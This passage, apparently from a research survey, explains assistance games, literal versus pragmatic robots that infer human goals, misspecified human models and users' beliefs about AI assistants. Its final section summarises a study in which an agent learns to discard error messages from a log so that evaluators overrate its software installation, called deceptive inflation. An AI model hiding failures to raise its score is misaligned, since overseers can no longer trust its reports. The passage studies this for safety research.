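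Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best result that the person and the robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. The two would agree in advance on what she would do for every possible θ and how the robot would respond to each of her actions, which would also settle the code for the two buttons. This simplifies the mathematics, because a single planner can then choose both strategies, and the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The researchers conceded that nobody can program the person to follow her half of the plan, and they left open how two independent parties would arrive at strategies that fit together.

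### Solving the game for a noisily rational person

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the programmed person with one who is noisily rational. On each turn, she sees what the robot is doing before she acts. If we leave out the state of the world and the robot's action, which also enter the equations, the solution has three parts.

1. **The person's choice.** P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, belief, goal)), where "belief" is the robot's current probability for each goal and Q is the total payoff that the pair can expect after the action. In the corridor example from the first section, the value of a step depended only on where the machines were. Here it also depends on what the robot thinks, so an action can be valuable because it corrects the robot's mistake.
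2. **The robot's update.** New belief(goal) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × belief(goal). This is Bayes' rule with the person's choice from part 1. The robot is pragmatic because it interprets her action as the choice of someone who is considering its effect on the robot.
3. **The value of an action.** Q(action, belief, goal) = payoff now + γ × expected Q on the next turn, given the new belief. On its own turn, the robot picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over the goals it considers possible.

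The value in part 3 depends on the new belief from part 2, which depends on the choice in part 1, which depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues resolve this circular dependence by starting from the last turn, where the value is just the payoff because there is no later turn for the robot's belief to affect. For each earlier turn, they look for a value and an update rule that are consistent with each other, as Shafto and colleagues did for teacher and learner.

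For example, in a simplified version of their cooking game with invented numbers, a person wants either salad, which needs spinach, or soup, which must not contain any. The robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that she wants salad. She can chop spinach or wait, and then the robot finishes whichever dish it thinks she is more likely to want, adding spinach itself if necessary. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

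A literal robot assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. In that case, someone who wanted salad could just as well wait and let the robot chop the spinach, so she would wait half the time. With β = 5, seeing her wait raises the robot's probability that she wants soup from 0.2 to only 0.33, so it makes salad.

A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants salad to chop the spinach, because waiting would suggest soup. With β = 5, she would wait by mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. If the robot sees a person wait, it therefore raises the probability that she wants soup to 0.97 and makes soup. Because waiting leads to soup, people who want salad have a good reason to chop the spinach, so the robot's expectation is correct.

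With β = 2.5, the probability of soup after she waits is 0.75, which is still high enough for the robot to make soup. With β = 1, she would make the right choice only 73 per cent of the time, and the probability of soup would be 0.40. The robot would then make salad whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either action, and the robot would learn nothing from her waiting. In this game, waiting can mean "soup" only if β is above about 1.4, and even then there is another solution in which the robot ignores her waiting.

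Fisac and colleagues' own two-recipe illustration follows the same pattern. The person makes the same moves whichever robot she has, but only the pragmatic robot makes her soup. Fisac and colleagues also simulated a game with four recipes, which the robot at first considered equally likely. In the literal version, the person acted without considering what the robot would infer, and the robot assumed this.

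| Person's rationality | Success, literal | Success, pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage almost disappears at β = 1. The right dish is worth 1, so a person with β = 1 prefers an action that guarantees success to one that guarantees failure by odds of only 2.7 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 at β = 5. Her actions are weak evidence of what she wants, however the robot interprets them, and she also spoils more dishes herself. The gain is large when her choices are less noisy. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot did about as well as a literal pair in which the person was perfectly rational.

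However, the person was simulated and followed exactly the rule the robot assumed, so 97 per cent is what the method can achieve when its assumptions are true. The comparison also changed both partners at once, so it does not measure how well a pragmatic robot would do with a literal person.

The model also assumes that the person knows what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues suggest that she could infer this from its behaviour, and that noise in her choices can stand for her errors. Treating errors as noise is reasonable if they are small and random, but someone who thinks the robot saw her shopping list when it didn't will keep making the same mistake. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to consider every belief the robot might come to hold. Problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time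 as they grow.

### Larger games and real players

Researchers have since made assistance games more practical, usually by giving up part of this solution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the mutual reasoning but restrict the games. They identify a class in which a single action can reveal the goal and one round of reasoning about each other is enough to reach the best joint strategy. For assistance games in general, they still consider the calculation too slow to run while the robot is working.

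In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how a person and an assistant can coordinate without an agreement over many rounds. The person's goal may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her action and the resulting payoff. Both follow learning rules that, in the long run, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the payoff of the best fixed joint plan. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming that a conjecture most computer scientists believe is true.

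The person and the assistant approach the guaranteed level faster if they start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to strategies for the assistant. To halve the shortfall per round, they need about four times as many rounds with the code and sixteen times as many without it, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the method also demands a lot of someone who wants help, because she has to follow an algorithm too, computing a good plan for both of them and changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

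In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that, without seeing the plan, helps real people build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Earlier studies had mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, but this game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. To make the problem manageable, they fixed a model of the person in advance and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and during training a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

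Laidlaw and colleagues first had to find a realistic model of the person. They trained two models to build houses by maximizing the payoff, one of them with a method that approximates noisy rationality. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. After five minutes, the noisily rational model had finished 96 per cent of the house, while people had finished 42 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players matched people much more closely, and they used it to train the final assistant. This counts against relying on noisy rationality alone in a complicated task, even if it works well in small grids.

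With the simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove the other wrong blocks.

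The assistant therefore treats a correction as evidence about the whole plan, as a pragmatic robot would. But it learned to do so from a model of the player that stayed fixed throughout training. That model was based on recordings that included sessions with a human helper, so it may reflect some of the ways people adapt to a helper. Unlike the person in Fisac and colleagues' solution, however, it could not adapt further as the assistant improved. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also fixes a model of the user in advance, but tests its assistant on simulated users who behave differently from that model.

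## Whether a machine should assume that it is being taught

Fisac and colleagues paired their pragmatic robot only with a simulated person who was teaching it. A person in a real kitchen may just be making dinner, and a robot that assumes she is teaching will read messages into her ordinary movements. If she is teaching and the robot assumes she isn't, it will miss part of what she means. A designer who can't know which kind of person will use the robot has to decide which mistake to risk.

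*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates both mistakes with a robot that may use the pavement and watches a person to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that she can. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes that she is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that she is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. The pragmatic robot is too certain if she is literal, and the literal robot is not certain enough if she is pedagogic.

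### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan prove that the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the better one to make. They write U(person, robot) for the average payoff of a pair and assume four things:

1. The person and the robot receive the same payoff, as in an assistance game. It can be the value of the finished task or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal.
2. The literal robot is a best response to the literal person, meaning that no other robot would earn more with her.
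3. The pedagogic person is an improving response to the literal robot, meaning that she earns at least as much with it as the literal person does.
4. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic person.

The third assumption is deliberately weak. It lets her teach badly and irrationally, as long as her teaching does no harm with a literal robot. The proof then takes three lines:

- U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), by assumption 4.
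- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), by assumption 3.
- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), by assumption 2.

On any task, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person. The same proof works for any two neighbouring levels of level-k reasoning.

However, a designer has to choose a robot without knowing who will use it. The pragmatic robot does better if that person teaches, and otherwise the literal robot does. The proof shows that the literal robot has the better worst case. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and how large the gaps in the ranking are, and the proof establishes neither.

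### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile game for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people, some to do the task and some to teach it. Their robots began with all eight sets of rules equally likely, updated after every step and finally guessed the most probable set. The literal robot assumed noisy rationality. The pragmatic robot assumed a person who values each step at

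points + κ × (rise in the literal robot's probability for the true rules)

where κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the settings from a follow-up study, which had chosen them to resemble what people did.

With simulated people who followed these models, the pragmatic robot learned best from teachers, as the proof requires. With real people, the pragmatic robot did worst when the person was only doing the task, and significantly worse than the literal robot did with teachers, which also agrees with the proof. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the pragmatic robot gained nothing from correctly assuming that the person was teaching. Human learners in *Communication in Action* also gained little accuracy from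 knowing that they were watching a teacher.

The fourth assumption failed. The pragmatic robot was a best response to a model of a teacher, but the real teachers departed from that model. Milli and Dragan first suspected that some of the teachers had not been teaching all the time. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teachers. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

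They also tried a mixture in which each teacher follows the pedagogic model with probability α at every step and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teachers best overall, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and a few such steps are enough to make its fit very poor. Estimates of α for individual teachers fell roughly into two clusters. The pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time when every simulated teacher had an α of 0.5, but 90 per cent of the time when the simulated teachers had the values estimated for real individuals.

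Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one. Part-time teaching therefore explains only some of the pragmatic robot's trouble with real people, and Milli and Dragan concede that they don't know what explains the rest. They consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer a literal robot, because it performed better despite them. But the evidence comes from one small game, and from people who expected another person to watch a recording. They couldn't see what the learner had concluded and correct it, as a person working beside a robot could.

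### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pragmatic robot by building it around the mixture, which had predicted the teachers' steps much better, but the robot's accuracy didn't improve. They use a small example with two goals and three possible observations to show that a better model of behaviour can make inference worse. In a kitchen version of this example, a person who wants salad either chops spinach or waits, and a person who wants soup either waits or boils water. The data consist of nine observations, three from people who wanted salad and six from people who wanted soup.

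| Goal and action | Times observed | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: chops spinach | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Salad: waits | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Soup: waits | 2 of 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Soup: boils water | 4 of 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the proportions in the data exactly, while the second reverses them for the soup-makers. Given the goals, the first assigns the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033. The second assigns them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, a quarter of that probability.

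A robot can also use each model to infer the goals from the actions, starting from even odds. Under both models, spinach can only mean salad and boiling water can only mean soup, so the models differ only on the three people who waited. For each of them, the first model gives both goals a probability of 1/2, so it assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. The second model gives soup a probability of 2/3. Two of the three did want soup, so it assigns the correct answers a joint probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.148. The second model is therefore better at inferring goals, even though it is worse at predicting actions. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse this result.)

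The second model succeeds here partly by luck. The robot started from even odds even though soup was twice as common as salad in the data, and the model's mistake about waiting happens to offset that error. If the robot had started with the right odds, the first model would have scored 0.148 and the second 0.128.

The general point survives this objection. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, is

ln P(action | goal) = ln P(goal | action) + ln P(action) − ln P(goal)

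The left side measures how well a model predicts behaviour, and the first term on the right measures how well it infers goals. The prior fixes the last term. The remaining term, P(action), measures how well the model predicts what people do regardless of what they want. A model can improve this term alone, for instance by learning that people often pause, while getting worse at telling one goal from another.

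### A literal robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal robot has its own weakness, which remains however skilled the person is. In their block-building task, one block already stands on another. The person adds a block, then the robot adds one. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

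Let b be the robot's starting probability for A. A perfectly rational literal person who wants A places her block at the side. If she wants B, either position is equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. After a side placement, the literal robot's probability for A is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This probability is a ceiling, because it is even lower if the robot expects her to make mistakes. For b = 0.2 the ceiling is 1/3, so the robot still thinks B more likely, puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and adds the side block, so she gets B either way. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3, since the ceiling is then below one half.

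The same problem arises outside the blocks example. Suppose every best action for A is also a best action for B, with k best actions for A and m for B. The ceiling is then mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If the two goals have the same best actions, the ceiling equals b and the literal robot learns nothing.

A pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by considering what a pedagogic person would do. If she wants B, placing a side block would leave a literal robot unsure and more likely to make a mistake, while a top block would leave no doubt. She therefore signals B with a top block, so the pragmatic robot can take a side block to mean A. As the person becomes perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot's probability for A after a side block approaches 1 from any starting value. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this convention to a focal point. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person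 does, and so gives her more control over the result, even if its model of her is inaccurate.

### The four pairings compared

Both arguments can be checked in the block task. Neither paper gives the average payoffs of the four pairings, so the figures below are new calculations from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's payoffs. They assume that b is 0.2, that this is also how often people want A, that the person makes no mistakes, and that each robot always takes the best action given its beliefs.

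1. A person who wants A places a side block, whether she is literal or pedagogic. If she wants B, the literal person chooses the side or the top with equal probability and the pedagogic person always chooses the top.
2. The literal robot answers a side block with a top block and a top block with a side block. It therefore always completes B.
3. The pragmatic robot takes a side block to mean A and a top block to mean B. Both conclusions call for a side block next, so it always adds one, and the person's own block decides the shape.
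4. A completed goal earns 2, and one right block with one wrong block earns 0. The average is 0.2 × the payoff when she wants A + 0.8 × the payoff when she wants B.

| Pairing | She wants A | She wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal robot, literal person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

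The averages fall in the order that Milli and Dragan proved. The two middle pairings tie because nothing the person does can change what the literal robot builds, which is Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's complaint. Anyone who teaches can correct the pragmatic robot, but it misreads a literal person who wants B and happens to place a side block.

Which robot is better now depends on t, the probability that a person who wants B signals it with a top block. The pragmatic robot earns 0.4 + 1.6t on average and the literal robot earns 1.6, so the pragmatic robot is better if t is above 0.75. The data on people are mixed. If 70 per cent of people always sent the clear signal and the rest chose at random, t would be 0.85 and the pragmatic robot would earn 1.76. But in Ho and colleagues' first experiment, teachers took the clearer route only about 61 per cent of the time, and at that rate the pragmatic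 robot would earn 1.37. Both percentages come from other tasks, and the teachers in that experiment had less reason to be clear, since reaching the goal would reveal it anyway.

People must also signal more reliably when A is rarer. If b is 0.05, t would have to be above about 0.95. If b is above one third, the literal robot also answers a side block with a side block, so the two robots behave alike.

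The literal robot does better on average when most people are new to it and want the usual thing. But this average doesn't account for what people can do after a mistake. Someone the pragmatic robot has misread can place a top block next time, while someone who wants A from the literal robot has nothing better to try. This is a strong argument for the pragmatic robot when people use the same robot repeatedly and can see its mistakes.

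### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem concerns games in which the reasoning can stop at the pragmatic robot, without a more sophisticated person who reasons about that robot in turn. It has three conditions:

- **Separate signals.** Every goal has at least one best action for the pedagogic person, and no such action is best for two goals.
- **No cost.** After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
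- **Near-perfect rationality.** The result holds in the limit where both parties almost never choose a worse action.

The proof is short. The first and third conditions make the robot certain of the right goal after one action, and the second ensures that the pair then earns as much as a fully informed team could. Since no pair of strategies can beat that, neither the human nor the robot can gain by changing strategy alone. A program can check the first two conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

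A task can easily fall outside this class. In the paperclip game, for example, the person had to give something up to send her signal, and she had only three actions for infinitely many possible values of θ.

The rationality condition is hard to meet even in the block task. The pedagogic person prefers a top block for B because a literal robot might make a mistake after a side block. If the imagined robot hardly ever makes mistakes, her preference almost disappears, and if it never does, she is indifferent. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, the paper's equations imply that a side block will raise the pragmatic robot's probability for A above one half only if the person's own β exceeds about 2.7. With β = 10 for the imagined robot, the person's would have to be about 550. A real person might make the same choice simply by noticing that only B calls for a top block, but the paper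 reports only calculations for this task, with no human participants.

### How much a wrong model matters

The dispute is one case of a wider question about misspecification, a mismatch between the machine's model of people and how people behave. Theorists have reached both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions about it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result for a machine that picks the goal under which the recorded actions are most likely.

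Their gloomy result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the machine assumes, yet whose goal it gets badly wrong. The construction changes her behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which makes it an unlikely accident. Their hopeful result rules out such abrupt changes:

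expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch in behaviour

Here the mismatch is the divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c is larger when an action's probability falls more sharply as the goal moves away from the one that best fits the action. The result holds under strong log-concavity, which means roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as the goal changes, it cannot become more attractive again as the change continues. Hong and colleagues found small inference errors in simulated tasks with several common biases and with data from real people, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

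This is consistent with the kitchen example, because a better model of behaviour lowers only the upper limit on the error, and the error itself can still rise beneath it. Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They work out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the error below a chosen threshold, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

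Simulations suggest that a machine's ignorance of how people err does more damage than the errors do. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much. Across the tasks tested, such wrong assumptions did far more harm than differences in the kind of irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a machine that is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, her choice is the worst for her true goal among the options the machine assumes she had, so its estimate moves towards the opposite goal. Other mistakes about her options do much less harm, so a designer may be able to err on the safer side, as Milli and Dragan also advise.

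### Learning whether the person is teaching

A robot need not settle in advance whether people teach. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have it infer the person's goal and her way of teaching together:

P(goal, strategy | action) ∝ P(action | goal, strategy) × P(goal, strategy)

In one example, a person points to one short screw and the robot sorts the others into short and long. If she tends to pick the longest screw that still counts as short, the boundary is probably just above that screw's length. If she picks any short screw at random, the boundary could be much higher. Over several rounds, picks that cluster near one length suggest the first strategy, and scattered picks suggest the second.

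Across 100,000 simulated users, this robot made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. Even when 90 per cent of users pointed near the boundary and the robot had expected half to, it approached the performance of a robot that knew each user's strategy. But on the first round it did no better than a robot that averaged over the two strategies, and each user kept the same strategy whatever the robot did.

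In the block task with b = 0.2, such a robot should act pragmatically on a first meeting only if it thinks the person is more likely than not to be teaching. Over ten rounds, a teacher who wants A a fifth of the time would place about two side blocks, and a literal person with the same preference would place about six. But a teacher who wants A three fifths of the time would also place about six, so without other evidence of what people want, the robot cannot tell that teacher from the literal person.

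Milli and Dragan had their robot estimate how pedagogic each person was, and report that this made no difference. But the result they plot gives every person the same α, so it is a weak test of a robot that learns about individuals. A stronger objection to such estimates is that real teachers departed from both models, so a robot that chooses between them may still end up with a wrong one.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, acknowledge the same limit. Their robot shares control of a moving system with a person and continually estimates her level of reasoning, starting with a level-0 person who ignores the robot. It gives recent movements more weight and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the levels it considers possible. In a simulated task, this worked better than responding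 only to the most probable level. But the robot cannot recognize behaviour outside its prepared list of levels, and both partners already know the goal, so the study avoids the hardest part of the problem.

A more cautious approach is to keep the literal model but trust some evidence less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It lets β vary with the answers being judged, rather than using one value throughout, so that judgements that may be biased can count for less.

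Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an assistant can also work without a model of the person, using any learning rule that keeps up well enough with a changing best strategy. But it needs the payoff after each round, which few people would supply, and the guarantee assumes that the person's changing goals don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

Milli and Dragan would rather help people teach better than have robots assume that they already teach well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this approach with a robot arm that moves a mug to the edge of a table. In one condition of its user study, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed how it would move. In the third, it explained which part of the task it didn't understand, such as how to treat a nearby laptop, and participants were to demonstrate just that part. The robot interprets these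 targeted demonstrations differently from ordinary ones, with good reason, because it asked for the lesson. By explaining, it also tells the person what it does not yet know, which she would otherwise have to guess.

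## When people are wrong about what the machine knows

People who give a machine instructions sometimes guess wrong about what it knows. A machine that assumes everyone has guessed right will misread them, so it should treat the person's model of the listener as one more unknown and average over the possibilities:

P(goal | message) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(m) × P(message | goal, m)

Here m is a possible model of the listener, such as "the assistant can see my screen". P(m) is the probability that the person holds that model, and Σ sums over all the models under consideration. The formula assumes that what she wants is independent of what she believes about the machine.

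### The request with two unknowns

Suppose the manager knows about both files. She has the final version open on her screen, but she and the assistant last discussed the draft. The assistant can see both the screen and the conversation, and she is equally likely to mean either file.

If she thinks the assistant can see her screen, she will expect it to take "the report" to mean the open file. She then writes "the report" with probability 0.9 when she wants the final version and 0.1 when she wants the draft, and otherwise gives the file's exact name. If she thinks it can't see her screen, she will expect it to take "the report" to mean the file they discussed, and the two probabilities are reversed. These figures are invented, and the results that follow are new calculations from them.

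If 80 per cent of users think the assistant sees the screen, the sum for the final version is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For the draft it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The two sums add up to one, so the probability that the manager means the final version is 0.74. If only 20 per cent of users think the assistant sees the screen, that probability is 0.26, and the assistant should archive the draft.

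An assistant that assumed everyone knows what it sees would give the final version a probability of 0.9. If only 20 per cent of users know what it sees, it would misinterpret three quarters of the vague requests.

With the 80 per cent figure, the request leaves four possibilities:

| | She wants the final version | She wants the draft |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks it sees the screen | 0.72 | 0.08 |
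| She thinks it does not | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The top row still adds up to 0.80, so the message is no evidence of what she believes. Because the two goals are equally likely, people write "the report" half the time whether or not they think the assistant sees the screen. If she wanted the final version four times out of five, people who think the assistant sees the screen would use the phrase in 74 per cent of their requests, and the others would use it in 26 per cent. The phrase would then be evidence about her beliefs as well.

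A correction can separate the two unknowns. If the assistant archives the final version and she replies that she wanted the draft, only the right-hand column is still possible. The probability that she thinks the assistant sees her screen falls from 0.80 to 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. The next time she writes "the report" in the same situation, the assistant should give the draft a probability of 0.65, if the mistake hasn't changed her mind about what the assistant can see.

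Her exact requests are informative too, because people name the file they don't expect the assistant to think of. Suppose one user thinks the assistant sees the screen, and she wants the final version four times out of five. Another thinks it doesn't, and she wants the draft four times out of five. Both write "the report" in 74 per cent of their requests. But the first user spells out "the draft" in 18 per cent of requests and "the final version" in 8 per cent, while the second does the reverse.

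### Many explanations for the same behaviour

These inferences work only because the assistant knows how often a person with a given goal and belief will write "the report". It might have to learn this from the same behaviour it uses to infer the goal and belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and how they act on it.

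They call whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour her planner. It includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal, even if it is only a planner that ignores the goal and always does the same thing. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation. In their version of the sum, the planner takes the place of m:

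P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(behaviour | goal, planner) × P(planner)

The left side has no value until somebody supplies P(planner).

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together, and by this measure some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, her only goal is to behave exactly as she does, and she pursues it perfectly. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. A programmer could construct each of these from a record of her behaviour with a few extra lines of code.

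Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a mirror image, with the goal and the planner both reversed. A woman who wants soup and cooks it sensibly behaves just like one who wants to avoid soup and always acts against her own interests. The mirror image takes about as long to describe, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. Whatever a machine does without further assumptions, there is a possible goal for which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would.

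Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a true account of human bias would need. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The mirror-image explanations remain even if the conjecture is false.

They conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions about people's likely goals and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives. The assumptions can be modest for an office assistant. It could assume that people choose words to be understood, know which file is open in front of them and seldom want the opposite of what they ask for. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but don't determine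 P(m), the share of people who hold each belief about the machine, which a designer can estimate by asking people what they believe.

### What people believe about assistants

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about what language models remember, with ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. The feature extracts notes from a user's conversations and retrieves them in later ones. Some participants thought memory lasts only as long as one conversation window. Others thought the company trains the model further on their conversations. A third group came closer to the real mechanism, saying that the model summarizes conversations and stores the important points. Many admitted they didn't know, including one who does AI research.

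These beliefs affect what people write. Some participants open a new chat to "reset" a model that is stuck on a bad instruction. If the model has stored that instruction, the user wrongly believes she has withdrawn it. Other participants leave information out because they expect the model to remember it. One skips definitions he has already given, and another hoped he would sometimes not need to state what information he wants. If the model has kept nothing, it lacks information these users think it has.

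The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and the interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is. Their answers may also have been right for some products and wrong for others. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares assistants with AI companions, found that some systems record what the user said while others also record what they inferred about her. Users may not be able to see how a system makes or changes these records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a ChatGPT memory entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. A user who thinks the assistant has stored only her job title would not expect that entry to affect its advice.

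People can also correctly observe what a machine does but misunderstand why it does it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that users of AI companions may correctly notice the companion adapting to them, but wrongly infer that it has changed in a lasting way or has come to care about them.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures people's beliefs about a model's abilities more precisely. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The study collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

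Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind. The pairs that did followed a pattern regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn. Given one pair of each kind, BERT could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the time. It gave an average probability of 0.46 that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues show how such beliefs can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and get more wrong answers than if she had used the first model only for arithmetic.

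They then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual performance of eight models of the time. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. For a user who required 99 per cent confidence, it matched them worst, though its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much smaller model. At this setting, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong, so they would have been about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 per cent confident in Alpaca's. More importantly, they would have been that confident in the wrong answers of every model tested. All eight models are now obsolete, and people's expectations have probably changed too.

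None of these studies measured how many people think an assistant can see their screen, which is the figure needed for the archive calculation. Designers would have to ask their own assistant's users, and ask again whenever its abilities changed.

### Judging work that one has only partly seen

People's false beliefs also affect training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally assumes that the people judging a system saw everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those people see only part of it.

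In one of their examples, an agent has to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can discard error messages before they reach the log. If the installation then fails, the log is empty, just as it would be if the agent had never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 3, a logged failure is worth −1, a hidden failure is worth −2 because nobody will fix it, and not trying is worth 0. Let p be the evaluator's probability that an empty log hides a failure.

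| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors in the log | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and discards errors | 0.5 | 1.5 − p |
| Does not try | 0 | −2p |

An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure, with p = 0.1, values discarding errors at 1.4. Training on her judgements therefore teaches the agent to discard errors, as it does whenever p is below 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates the agent's work, which raises the agent's training score. Their definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

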